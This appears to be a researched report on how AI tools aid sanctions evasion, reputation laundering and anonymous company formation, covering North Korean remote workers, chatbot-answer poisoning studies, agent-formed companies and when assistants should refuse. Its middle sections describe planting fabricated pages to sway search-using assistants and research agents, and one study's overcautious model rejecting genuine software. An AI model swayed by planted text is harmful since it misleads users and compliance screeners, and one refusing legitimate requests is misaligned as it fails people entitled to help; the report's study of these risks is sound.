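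FATF groups sanctions evasion schemes into four types: using intermediaries in third countries, hiding who owns a company, using cryptocurrency and other new technology, and exploiting shipping. All four involve some paperwork. A front company needs a website, a plausible line of business and letters to suppliers, and a cargo needs an invoice and a certificate of origin. Evaders also have to find out which goods are under export controls and which countries check them least. An AI model can do much of this writing and research, including in languages the evader doesn't speak.

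AI research may save sanctions evaders less work than it seems to, because much of the information is already public. FATF publishes ratings of how well each country it assesses enforces UN sanctions on weapons programmes, and anyone can use them to find countries where enforcement is weak. Only 16 per cent of the assessed countries are doing well, and only 10 per cent of those outside FATF's own membership.

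The other parts of sanctions evasion need willing people. More than 50 representatives of North Korean banks were working abroad in mid-2024, although the UN requires their host countries to expel them. In Russia and a neighbouring country, such bankers handled transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars over about a year. According to FATF, Iran's helpers include well-connected businesspeople who smuggle oil, along with banks, gold traders and currency exchange houses. North Korea also earns money from wigs and false eyelashes, which made up nearly 60 per cent of its exports to one neighbour in the first half of 2024. The wig trade needs workers to make the wigs and foreign firms to finish and sell them.

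People evading oil sanctions still need a shipowner to carry the oil and a bank to take the payment, even if a false certificate gets the cargo past a busy clerk. AI makes it easier to deceive the people involved, but this helps little when they already know they are helping to evade sanctions and want a share of the profit.

### North Korea's remote workers

In the best-documented use of AI to evade sanctions, North Korean programmers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false names and pass most of their wages to the state. North Korea sends some of them abroad and has others work from home. The scheme doesn't involve hiding property, but the employer unknowingly pays a sanctioned government and could be liable for doing so under American law. A UN panel estimated in 2024 that these workers bring in $250 million to $600 million a year.

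OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had closed accounts whose activity resembled this scheme. The users had ChatGPT write CVs, cover letters and interview answers for invented applicants, and invent people to act as their references. Once hired, they asked it for excuses for avoiding video calls or logging in from the wrong country. As for who was responsible, OpenAI said only that the pattern matched what others had published about North Korea.

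In August 2025, Anthropic said that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to get and keep jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies. Claude helped them invent work histories, pass coding tests and do the work once they were hired. Some of them seemed unable to program or write professional English without it. The regime used to spend years training each worker, and Anthropic concluded that AI had removed this bottleneck.

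Anthropic could see what its users typed, which is strong evidence of how they used the model. Its conclusions deserve less trust, because it couldn't see how many workers North Korea had before and after, or how many would have found jobs anyway. The US government had already warned employers about the scheme in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

Besides AI, the North Korean workers needed help from someone in the United States. Christina Chapman of Arizona helped them get jobs at more than 300 American companies. Employers mailed laptops to her house, and she kept them running there so that the workers appeared to be in the country. The scheme ran from 2020 to 2023 and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

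Like the accountant in Singapore, Chapman supplied things a model can't: an address and physical work. But AI suits her scheme unusually well, because an employer who hires a remote programmer is buying code and messages, and a model can produce both. AI helps less when a sanctioned client's holding company tries to open a bank account, because the bank wants to know who owns the company, and fluent writing doesn't establish that.

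Remote workers' wages are also only part of North Korea's income. According to FATF, its hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit in February 2025. That is more than twice the UN panel's highest estimate of the remote workers' annual earnings.

### Russia and Iran

There is no publicly known case of a model designing an ownership structure for a sanctioned oligarch. The American cases against Kerimov's and Potanin's networks involve trustees, fund managers and relatives, and OFAC's 2026 advisory doesn't mention AI among the methods OFAC has encountered. FATF's overview of Iran describes smugglers and money changers. AI companies have caught users linked to Russia and Iran, but mostly for hacking and propaganda rather than sanctions evasion. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in Russia, Iran or North Korea, though some people there get access through resellers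 or by faking their location.

FATF expects sanctioned states to exploit new technologies in the coming years. That is a safe forecast, but it is little help in judging whether AI will matter more than the cryptocurrency and shipping methods that already work.

The absence of an oligarch case is weaker evidence than it looks, because penalties can come years after the conduct. GVA's dealings with Kerimov ended in May 2021, and OFAC penalized the firm four years later. The trust in the lawyer's case ran from 2018 to 2022. The conduct that OFAC punished in 2025 therefore took place almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. OFAC has ten years to bring a case, so cases about what sanctioned people did in 2024 or 2025 may not become public until the 2030s.

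Governments also lost one of their main sources on North Korea's sanctions evasion in 2024, when the Security Council failed to renew the mandate of the UN panel that tracked it. Many countries had relied on the panel's twice-yearly reports to judge their own risks. AI companies' threat reports now fill part of that gap, but each company sees only how people use its own models.

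## Can AI clean a reputation as well as hide money?

Banks search for bad news about risky customers before accepting them, so a client whose companies and trusts are in order may still be refused an account. This adverse-media search is part of customer due diligence, the legal duty to identify a client, the beneficial owner and the purpose of the business, and to monitor the relationship. Universities can run the same kind of search on donors, and immigration officials can run it on visa applicants. But *Kleptocrats' trusted helpers* (Lemaître and Visser, 2023) found that schools and universities rarely check where fees and gifts come from.

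Reputation laundering is meant to keep damaging information out of the results of those searches. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Waking Up to Reputation Laundering as a Mechanism for Transnational Kleptocracy* (2022) defines it more broadly, as kleptocrats' attempts to distance themselves from the illicit source of their wealth. Reputation laundering is the last of U4's four kinds of help. It uses the same services as ordinary publicity, so the two differ mostly in what the client has done.

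### What a reputation firm does

Some clients improve their reputations by donating money. A donor can point to the donations when somebody raises the past, and benefits from being associated with the charity or university that accepts them. Chatham House, a London foreign-affairs institute, gives the example of Dmytro Firtash, a Ukrainian businessman who donated to universities and whom American prosecutors later charged.

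Reputation firms try to change what people find when they search online. The best-documented is Terakeet, of Syracuse, New York, which typically charges $5 million to $10 million a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a secretive firm tried (and failed)* (2026), a reprinted New York Times investigation, draws on internal documents, recordings and interviews with 20 current and former employees.

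One of Terakeet's clients was Yousef al-Otaiba, the United Arab Emirates' ambassador to Washington. In 2017 the Intercept reported that he had once had ties to sex workers and traffickers. Terakeet built him a personal website and wrote several profiles praising his leadership, which it supplied to institutions he had links with, including Harvard's Kennedy School and the Special Olympics. Two people who knew about the work said Terakeet also used a false account to add praise to his Wikipedia page. Wikipedia reversed those edits in 2021. By 2023 the Intercept story had dropped to the second page of Google's results, and most users now find it on the fifth. The UAE paid Terakeet more than $6 million from 2020 to 2022, though much of the firm's work for the country promoted tourism. Al-Otaiba declined to comment.

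Another Terakeet client, the private equity billionaire Robert F. Smith, admitted in a 2020 non-prosecution agreement with American prosecutors that he had taken part in an illegal scheme to conceal income and evade taxes. Terakeet built a site about his philanthropy and placed profiles of him with organisations he had supported. By 2023, the first 100 search results for his name included no prominent mention of the tax case. Smith also declined to comment. Neither case involves stolen public money, but a corrupt minister would want much the same service.

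Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found that a London communications firm had paid an editor to launder Wikipedia pages for high-profile clients. Alberto Fittarelli, a Citizen Lab researcher, says small edits are the effective ones because hardly anyone notices them.

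### Threatening the people who write

A client can also try to stop bad news from being published. Campaigners call lawsuits meant to silence critics SLAPPs, short for "strategic litigation against public participation". Lemaître and Visser cite a 2020 survey of investigative journalists from 41 countries, in which 73 per cent of respondents had faced legal threats, and a count of 570 SLAPP cases in Europe over ten years. England attracts many of these suits because the defendant carries the burden of proof and the costs are high.

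In 2021 the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich sued HarperCollins and the journalist Catherine Belton over her book *Putin's People*. They settled in December 2022, and the publisher and author agreed to amend the book. Lemaître and Visser treat the case as a SLAPP, but the label is hard to apply because an amendment may correct a real mistake.

A model can draft a threatening letter for almost nothing, which might tempt people who could never afford a libel lawyer. But the letter will still frighten an editor only if the sender looks able to pay for a lawsuit.

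### Text in bulk

AI's most obvious contribution is fast writing. Terakeet's staff had to make each profile of al-Otaiba different from the last because Google tends not to show near-copies. A language model can rewrite a profile fifty times in a few minutes.

Propagandists already work at this scale. According to Euromaidan Press' *The Register* (2025), a Russian operation called CopyCop launched more than 200 websites in 2025 and filled them with text from its own copies of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Some machine-written text also reaches real newspapers. Vanguard's *AI 'expert' exposed* describes articles that a pro-Russian campaign wrote with ChatGPT and attributed to an invented academic, Dr Manuel Godsin. One of South Africa's largest media groups published them as serious analysis, and other outlets picked them up.

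Both campaigns were political, and neither was meant to protect a rich individual, but they do show that writing is no longer the expensive part. Terakeet could also offer its clients respectable places to publish the text, whereas a model can't persuade Harvard to host a profile.

### When a chatbot does the reading

Many people now ask a chatbot about a person or company instead of reading a page of links. The chatbot searches the web, reads some of what it finds and writes a single answer. It may or may not read a story on page five of Google's results, so reputation firms now have a reason to try to influence its answer. Terakeet's chief executive, Mac Cummings, makes this part of his pitch, telling the New York Times that if organisations don't tell their own story, "third-party bias combined with generative AI will shape it for them."

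Planting a false claim in AI answers can be very easy. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* is an interview with Thomas Germain, who got ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews to repeat a lie. He was following up a tip that publishing an article on your own website could be enough to do this.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested this more systematically. A data void is a subject with little reliable material on the web. The researchers set up 56 of them, published one page of their own on each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The researchers' page appeared in the response in 31 per cent of all conditions, and in 42.3 per cent when it was on a site that search engines could find more easily. The assistants attached a warning to only 26.8 per cent of the planted material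 they cited or used. Asking in a sceptical tone helped slightly at best.

The design assumed that users would type the terms the attacker had chosen. That assumption is generous for a hoax product but realistic for a person, because anyone checking a client types the client's name. It is harder to find a name with almost no existing coverage, which the attack also requires. A provincial governor whom no foreign newspaper has written about nearly meets that condition, but a search for Isabel dos Santos immediately turns up Luanda Leaks.

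Models also differ greatly in how readily they accept what they read. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, inserted fabricated pages into the search results of 13 models and counted how often each recommended the product or service the pages promoted. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none; the average was 13.4 per cent. Sources that seemed independent of one another swayed the models more than repetition of a single source did. However, Sonnet 4.6 was overcautious in a side test without planted pages, rejecting a genuine piece of software in eight of ten trials. The researchers inserted the pages into the results themselves, so the figures do not reflect how hard it is to get a page to appear there.

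The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from China, where firms openly sell "generative engine optimisation" (GEO), the practice of getting clients into chatbots' answers. In March 2026, CGTN (2026) reported on a national consumer-rights broadcast that exposed the trade. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, then mapped one network behind it. They bought two articles about a company they had made up and, starting from the accounts that published them, traced 1,985 accounts and 466,357 apparent paid placements on three platforms. The typical account on Bilibili, one of the three, had nine followers, so very few people can have been reading its posts.

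The researchers then asked nine assistants the shopping questions that the articles targeted. Between 4.5 and 20 per cent of the pages the assistants cited came from the network, depending on how strictly one counts. Eight of the assistants named the network's clients in 52 per cent of answers and each category's leading brand in 68 per cent. This doesn't show that the articles worked, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named those clients anyway, and some clients had independent coverage. How much a client had published made no measurable difference.

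That last result fits with research on Russian propaganda that Guerra and colleagues cite, which attributed the Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' answers to a lack of other material rather than to the volume of propaganda. If the same holds for questions about people, legal threats that make a newspaper drop a story could also affect what assistants say, because a few favorable pages may then be all they can find.

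### Who is buying

Governments are the clearest political customers so far. In September 2025, Israel hired the firm of Brad Parscale, who had managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Israel has paid the firm $9 million for work that includes nine websites written for AI systems to pick up. Parscale's team says popular chatbots now use the sites but wouldn't provide data. When Axios asked ChatGPT a question in one site's wording, the answer cited none of them. A second firm, Piro, advertises "AI Story Optimization" and works with the Israeli government's advertising agency, according to foreign-agent filings described in 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*.

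The sellers are careful about what they promise private clients. Everything-PR's *Can You Pay to Remove Negative Info From ChatGPT?* (2026) looked at eight reputation brands and found guarantees for removing web pages but none for changing an AI answer. As a trade site for the publicity business, Everything-PR had little reason to play the service down. According to PPC Land's *How brands manipulate ChatGPT to dominate AI search results*, OpenAI says it acts against low-credibility and covert-influence sources.

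There is no public case of a kleptocrat paying to change what a chatbot says about him. The closest parallel is older and involves Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation firm that, Lemaître and Visser report, was suspected of helping kleptocrats "erase their past". The lack of cases proves little. Chatham House points out that public examples of any kind of reputation laundering are rare, because it only works while it goes unnoticed.

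Ruling families may not need to hire anyone to clean their reputations, because many of them control newspapers and broadcasters at home that AI assistants may cite. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a Washington advocacy group, found that chatbots usually cited propaganda from America's adversaries when asked about international conflicts, though what counts as propaganda is partly the group's own judgement. If assistants treat state media as ordinary news on wars, they may well do the same with a state-media profile of the president's daughter.

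### What a bank's software would read

Compliance staff used to do adverse-media searches by hand, but software is taking over some of the reading. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes an AI agent that does this screening. Such a tool could take in the same planted text as a chatbot. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) finds that similar agents, which break a question into many searches and write up the results, can absorb material that outsiders have added to sites anyone can edit. Nobody has published a test of planted text on a bank's own system, or a case in which planted text got a client through screening.

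Pushing a damaging story down the search results probably works less well against a bank than against someone casually looking up a name. Compliance searches usually pair the name with words such as "fraud" or "bribery", and software can keep checking results past the first page. Robert F. Smith's tax case is hard to find under his name alone, but adding the word "tax" would probably bring it up at once.

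A bigger worry is text that changes how the tool weighs bad news it has already found, for example by presenting an accusation as political or a case as closed. Such claims are sometimes true, which makes them hard to filter out. News that nobody planted can mislead in the same way, as the "acquitted" headline about dos Santos did. In *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, an opinion piece for bankers, Karataev (2026) argues that compliance now depends on recognising when not to trust what a machine has gathered.

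### Why more praise may not help

If anyone can produce a hundred flattering profiles for a few dollars, readers have little reason to trust them. AI also makes old reporting easier to find, including reporting in languages the reader doesn't know. On this view, AI hurts people with a disreputable past more than it helps them.

Publicists told the journalist Ben Smith (2025), in *PR pros have discovered how to influence the chatbots*, that established publications, even obscure trade journals, shaped chatbots' answers far more than social media campaigns did. Publicists have an interest in this claim because they make their living by pitching to journalists. If it is true, investigative reporting would also influence chatbots' answers.

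Work done to bury a story on Google may not hide it from AI assistants either. Grossman (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and Gemini, and compared the sources. The average overlap was below 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical lists; two lists of ten pages with three in common would score 0.18. An assistant might therefore turn up the Intercept story that Terakeet spent years pushing down. In the same study, ordinary search relied more on popular, government and university sites than the AI systems did. A system that draws on a wider range of sites will find more forgotten journalism, but probably more planted pages too.

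New facts can defeat even a well-funded reputation campaign. Terakeet's work for Kathryn Ruemmler, the top lawyer at Goldman Sachs, aimed to make at least 80 per cent of her first 30 Google results favourable, despite reports of her meetings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. On 30 January 2026 the US Justice Department released 3.5 million pages of Epstein files, and her name appeared in more than 10,000 of them. She announced her resignation within two weeks. The clean-up itself then became news. *Krishnamoorthi and Warren Press Goldman Sachs* (2026), from Krishnamoorthi's congressional office, shows two members of Congress questioning the bank about it. A kleptocrat in power has less to fear from such a release because he controls the prosecutors who hold the files, at least until a successor takes over.

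If AI makes written praise easy to produce, the status that donors buy should also become more valuable, because a model can't generate a seat on a charity's board or a building with the donor's name on it. Universities and think tanks are already prime targets, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Reputation Laundering in the University Sector of Open Societies*, and clients who find that written flattery no longer impresses a bank may give these institutions more money.

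## What changes when an AI agent can act as well as advise?

When an AI assistant writes a plan, a letter or a flattering profile, the client or a paid professional still has to use it. An AI agent can also file forms, open accounts and pay invoices, and in 2026 payment firms began selling this as a service. Enablers also supply things that advice alone can't replace, mostly names, addresses and accounts. Agents matter for laundering to the extent that they can obtain these without a person who is accountable for them.

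### What a company needs

An agent can handle most of the paperwork for a new company. People remain necessary at particular points.

| What the company needs | What an agent can do | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| A filing channel | Fill in and submit online forms | Someone signs as founder or owner |
| A verified human | Collect the details and pass them on | The human has to pass the check |
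| An address | Order one from a corporate service provider | Staff at the office accept court papers |
| A payment method | Pay within set limits | The account holder sets the limits |
| A bank account | Complete the application | The bank wants a named owner it accepts |
| A crypto wallet | Create and use one | Usually nobody, until the crypto has to become ordinary money |

Online company registration is widespread. In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an article in the anti-money-laundering magazine ACAMS Today, Andres Knobel of the campaign group Tax Justice Network notes that EU law requires member states to allow remote formation of at least private limited companies. Estonia can register one in under two hours. Knobel adds that Britain's form has fields for the name and address of each initial shareholder, who may be a human or another company. An AI agent is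 neither, so it has to file on someone's behalf or give false information.

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, has traditionally required very little information about who is behind a company. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) explains that anyone may sign the formation document for a Delaware corporation, and the signer need not know who the owner is. The company needs an office in the state, usually that of a corporate service provider that acts for many companies, and a human contact who can receive legal papers from the provider. The owner can hire someone to be that contact. LoPucki thought a federal bill on disclosing owners was unlikely to pass. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

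Once a shell company exists, an AI agent can probably run it, because it needs far less management than the shop an agent already runs in San Francisco. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that the agent, called Luna, has managed the shop since April and sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff.

### Agents that have formed companies

The American financial technology firm Meow announced on 28 May 2026 that an agent could form a company in any US state, open its bank account, issue a card and send an invoice in one conversation. Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, says that by default the agent can't move money on its own. The customer decides whether to allow transfers, sets limits on them, and completes sensitive steps through a secure link outside the chat.

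Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* describes an identity check in which the agent asks for the type of company, the state, a name and the beneficial owner, and verification runs through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. The whole process takes about fifteen minutes. The agent enters the information, but a human owns the company, directly or through a parent company, and controls the money.

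Meow suggests giving every agent a separate company. This keeps an honest founder's books tidy and limits the damage if one project fails. Launderers also use many companies, as in the American drug-money scheme that had 150. But if a customer formed dozens of companies through Meow, Meow would have the same beneficial owner's name on record for all of them, unless the customer used other people's names.

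ClawBank, a start-up, made a bolder claim on 1 May, when it announced that its agent, Manfred, had formed a company. JBizNews reports that the company is registered in Ohio. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), Manfred filled in the federal form for a tax number, opened an insured bank account in the company's name and set up a wallet for more than 30 cryptocurrencies. ClawBank planned to have Manfred trading them by the end of the month.

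It is unclear from the published accounts who signed the Ohio filing. BlockEden.xyz says the bank received the customer identification that American law requires, but not whose identity it was. On the tax form, the Internal Revenue Service requires all applicants except government bodies to name an individual as the "responsible party". Griffin (2026), a technology writer, notes that under American law only a person or a registered entity can own a company or be liable for it, which leaves a human developer behind ClawBank. Most likely, somebody connected with ClawBank supplied a name and passed the bank's check.

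ClawBank also had a product to promote, since it said in the same announcement that other agents could now use its system to launch companies. Manfred's manifesto is weak evidence because it includes a boast about having liberated "uploaded KGB lobsters", which comes from a novel by Charles Stross.

### How agents pay

An agent can spend money through an ordinary card or bank account, whose holder has passed the bank's checks and is normally responsible for what the agent does. It can also use a cryptocurrency wallet, which at its simplest is a pair of cryptographic keys. Software can generate the keys in a moment, and whoever holds the secret key controls the money, so nobody has to prove who they are.

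Stablecoins suit agents because their issuers promise to keep each token worth a dollar or a unit of another currency. The Miami Herald (2026) names Visa, Stripe and x402, a web payment standard, as competitors in the new market for agent payments.

A wallet removes the need for a verified human only while the money stays in crypto. Agents do little to make cashing out easier, but payment cards linked to stablecoin wallets might. China Money Network, summarising an Economist investigation, reports that some card providers didn't ask for identity documents or failed to check them properly, and that some advertised this.

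Such cards would be useful to a fraudster who wants to buy laptops and flights. They are a poor way to buy a villa, because the land registry requires a named owner and some providers cap certain payments. The biggest stablecoin issuers can also freeze tokens, so a minister with $10 million in a wallet could lose access to it if the police asked the issuer to act.

Some firms want to tie each agent to a known party. Rentier Digital, a technology blog, reports that Indicio, a digital identity company, is building cryptographic checks so that banks can authenticate agents deployed by regulated institutions. This would help a bank tell a genuine agent from an impostor, but it would do little to expose a customer who is fronting for someone else, since the agent's credentials would lead back to that customer.

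### Could a company have nobody in charge?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows software to run a company without human control. A program can't own property or make contracts, but a limited liability company can, and its founders have great freedom to decide how it is run. A founder could sign an agreement binding the company to a program's decisions, then leave the company.

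The obstacle is that a company normally needs at least one member, meaning an owner. Bayern reads New York's statute, and a model law that other states have drawn on, as allowing a company with no members. If that reading fails, he says, two companies could each be the other's only member. *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence* (Burri, 2016) summarises a paper co-written with Bayern and four others that makes a similar argument about company law more generally.

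Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, disagrees. According to LoPucki, he objects that both statutes let a company exist without members only for a short time. LoPucki also doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes but thinks the pair of companies would work. Scherer returned to the legal status of autonomous systems in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018).

LoPucki tested a related point by forming a Delaware corporation whose founding document said it had no board of directors and would be managed by another company. Delaware accepted the filing, which is decent evidence of what a registry will allow, but a judge might disagree if someone sued.

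Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejects the idea that courts would find a way to stop such companies because they are too strange or because judges fear robots. In a blog post the same year, Bayern (2019) asked how a company with no members differs from one with thousands who can act only unanimously, if at all. He added that one permissive jurisdiction is probably enough, because other jurisdictions generally respect the rules under which a company was formed.

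### Would criminals use such companies?

LoPucki accepts that software-run companies are possible and thinks they would do best in crime. A forged human identity can always be discovered, but a real company can lawfully rent an office, hold an account and hire people to appear for it. Nobody can jail a program, and if one government shut the company down, copies in other countries would survive. The person who launched the company might also escape conviction, because prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone who had given up control intended a later crime.

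Bayern answers that software can already do all this with one "willing collaborator" who is a legal person. LoPucki replies that human collaborators have limits to their ruthlessness, fear prison and can't be copied.

Bayern has a strong point about money laundering, since willing collaborators are easy to find. The best argument on LoPucki's side is that a company without a front man has nobody to confess, and a World Bank study he cites found that front men usually confess when the police arrive.

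Such a company would still be a poor place to keep stolen money. LoPucki's definition requires that no human can control it. A minister who could call the money back would be its beneficial owner, as he would be with any other shell company. If he couldn't call it back, he could lose it if the program failed, and he would have no legal claim against anyone. LoPucki suggests that a founder could program the company to pay him, but then investigators could follow the payments. The arrangement might better suit someone who wants to fund terrorism after his death than someone who wants to spend the money himself.

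Eight years after LoPucki's article, no company is publicly known to have no human behind it. Knobel thinks "humanless companies" may already exist unnoticed, because so few countries publish the names of companies' beneficial owners. That is possible, but he gives no example.

### Delaware's draft law

Delaware is considering a type of company that software would openly manage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* that banning such companies would drive them offshore, beyond the reach of any court, and that making them visible is better. Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the industry side of the project.

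The draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would set up a supervised trial lasting 30 months. An AI agent would manage each "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, and the company couldn't do banking business. Despite the name, a person would remain involved at several points:

- The AIC must have one owner, which signs the formation document under penalty of perjury, and a human being to act for that owner.
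- It needs a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware, who must follow state rules on verifying identities.
- Before dealing with anyone, it must disclose its owner's name, contact details and registration number.
- The AI agent must record every action it takes, and the owner must be able to shut it down.

The bill also presumes, unusually, that the AI agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intends the foreseeable results of its acts. The owner is generally not liable for the conduct of an adequately funded company, but loses that protection by using the company for fraud or a willful violation of the law.

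The draft doesn't list the beneficial owner among the information that trial applicants must provide, which could make concealment easier. Applicants must be Delaware companies or similar entities, not individuals, so the public formation document would name the entity but not the people behind it. The application does cover the criminal records of key staff, and state officials could ask for more information. An AIC can't own another AIC, which rules out Bayern's pair of companies within the scheme, but an ordinary shell company could own one.

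Even so, a launderer would have little reason to apply, because an ordinary Delaware company doesn't need a committee, a log of every action or a warning to customers. The AIC would be more useful as a model for rules that might apply to agents elsewhere, especially an agent's duty to say whom it acts for.

The proposal faces opposition. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that House Oversight Committee chair James Comer wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents. Quinn notes that nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly as of 19 November, and that it would exempt many of the trial's records from the state's freedom of information law.

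### When a real person lends a name

Knobel would address humanless companies by requiring every company to have at least one human, who would be liable if nobody else was. That person would preferably live in the country and prove their identity face to face, perhaps with confirmation from a licensed professional. He would suspend remote company formation until officials can tell real video from fake. He would also repeat the check whenever a company changes hands, since an AI agent could otherwise buy a ready-made company.

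Britain has adopted part of this approach. Its registry, Companies House, used to accept names without checking them. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and the people who own or control companies have had to verify their identity through a government service or an authorised agent such as an accountant. British law already required every company to have at least one human director. An AI agent acting alone can't satisfy these rules honestly, and anyone registering an invented person now has to get past a document check. AI-made forgeries can weaken any online check, which is why Knobel wants people to turn up in person.

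None of this stops a real person from lending an identity. The Singapore accountant who fronted three companies for a foreign syndicate was human, resident and professionally qualified, so he would have passed every test Knobel proposes. Christina Chapman, who hosted the North Korean workers' laptops, would also have passed an identity check. ACAMS Today acknowledges that an agent could remotely hire a nominee to form a company in person. This is tolerable for Knobel's purpose, because there would still be someone to hold responsible. But the nominee would be less help in finding a minister's money, having perhaps never learned whose it was.

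Agents might even increase the number of people who lend their names to companies as nominees. Finding nominees, telling them what to sign, paying them and reminding them about annual filings is tedious, and much of it is done through messages. An agent could do this for many nominees at once. There is no public evidence of anyone using agents this way with company directors, though organisers of money mules already manage people remotely.

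Verification helps more with nominees who front for many companies. If the registry ties all of a person's appointments to one verified identity, it can identify someone who is a director of 300 companies, which was harder when they could use three spellings of their name. An enabler can respond by spreading the companies among more people, but has to recruit them first.

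## Which requests about companies and trusts should an assistant refuse?

Unlike a bank, which can ask to see a passport, an AI assistant usually has only the text of a conversation, and different people often type the same text. Suppose someone asks how a holding company (a company that exists to own other companies) works and whose name appears on the public register. The person asking might be a founder preparing to take on investors, a journalist trying to make sense of a leak, or a compliance officer trying to understand a customer. It might also be a divorcing spouse who wants to hide a house or suspects the other spouse of hiding one, or a minister's nephew looking for somewhere to put his uncle's money.

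### What gives a request away

The clearest sign that an assistant should refuse is that the user wants to deceive a specific check, for example by making a bank or registry believe that someone else owns the company. That deception is itself wrongdoing, and few honest purposes require it. Even a trainer writing exercises for bank staff needs only the warning signs, rather than a story that would fool a real bank.

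An assistant should refuse if a user says the money is a bribe, but hardly anyone will say so. A user's silence about the source of the money means little, since founders of legitimate companies don't explain where their savings came from either. Public office makes corruption more likely, but ministers and their relatives may lawfully own flats. Urgency is the weakest signal because honest deals have deadlines too, though it matters more when the deadline is an audit, a court order or an expected sanctions listing.

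A careful launderer will leave all of this out, but then the assistant can't fit its advice to his situation. Without details about the minister, it can explain trusts in general but not what a bank is likely to ask about this one. The launderer can also split the job into harmless-looking questions, although he then has to know which questions to ask and how to put the answers together.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic tries to train into its models, suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the reply that works best across all of them. Suppose 1,000 people ask how a holding company works, and five of them have stolen money to hide. Refusing would fail 995 people and inconvenience five. It would be justified only if helping one of the five does more than 199 times as much harm as helping one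 of the others does good. That is unlikely, since law firms explain this on their websites.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a false account of a company's ownership to give to a bank, and 950 of them mean to use it. Refusing is worthwhile if the harm from each dishonest user exceeds a nineteenth of the benefit to each honest one. Nobody knows the real proportions, but signals in a request matter because they change how many of the people sending it are likely to be dishonest.

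### When the client wrote the law

A rule against helping with illegal acts would lead an assistant to refuse a petty fraudster who was honest about his plans, but not a president's daughter who was equally honest about plans that were legal. Spotlight on Corruption's *Gatekeepers, Enablers or Technicians?* (2025) calls work for clients like her "lawful but awful", a phrase from a 2005 article by Nikos Passas. Spotlight, a British charity, based the report on academic research for GI ACE, an anti-corruption research programme funded by the British government.

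Anti-money-laundering law targets the proceeds of crime, but a ruling family's money may not count as criminal proceeds under its own country's law. Spotlight points out that a solicitor could check such a client thoroughly and still have no grounds to suspect laundering.

Spotlight gives four examples of wealth that gets past the checks for different reasons. A dictator's daughter who wants a company in the British Virgin Islands received an infrastructure project by presidential decree, so she has committed no crime at home. A businessman committed a crime by bribing ministers to win contracts, but the evidence can't be obtained. The chairman of a state bank who embezzled from it wants advice on operating a bank in Britain, and a Russian oligarch wants to sue a journalist. British anti-money-laundering rules don't cover the legal advice or the lawsuit. The label "lawful but awful" therefore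 also covers some outright crimes that nobody can prove.

In all four cases, the lawyer decides whether to help the client. Spotlight reviewed the codes of conduct of 20 British law firms and found that none mentioned kleptocracy or grand corruption. Its 28 interviews, mostly with lawyers, suggest that firms tend to leave the ethics of choosing clients to the compliance department.

Dentons, a global law firm, acted for a state-owned bank's chairman who was buying expensive London property. An intelligence report had urged "extreme caution", and the firm's general counsel had misgivings. He wrote that the risk of helping with an improper transaction could be "very high", but that the firm could still act "for an appropriate reward" if it managed the matter closely. Others in the firm overruled his doubts. A tribunal found that Dentons had broken the money-laundering regulations by not properly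 checking the client's wealth, but cleared it of professional misconduct. In March 2025 the High Court ruled that any breach of those regulations is also a breach of professional duties.

### What the AI companies have written down

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all prohibit help with crime but say little about money laundering specifically. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans illegal activity, fraud and falsified financial records. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the policy. It mentions money laundering only to allow screening for it on accounts whose holders have agreed. The policy is more specific about reputation laundering. Users may not hide who is paying for a message meant to influence the public, or plant material with a false origin where AI systems will pick it up.

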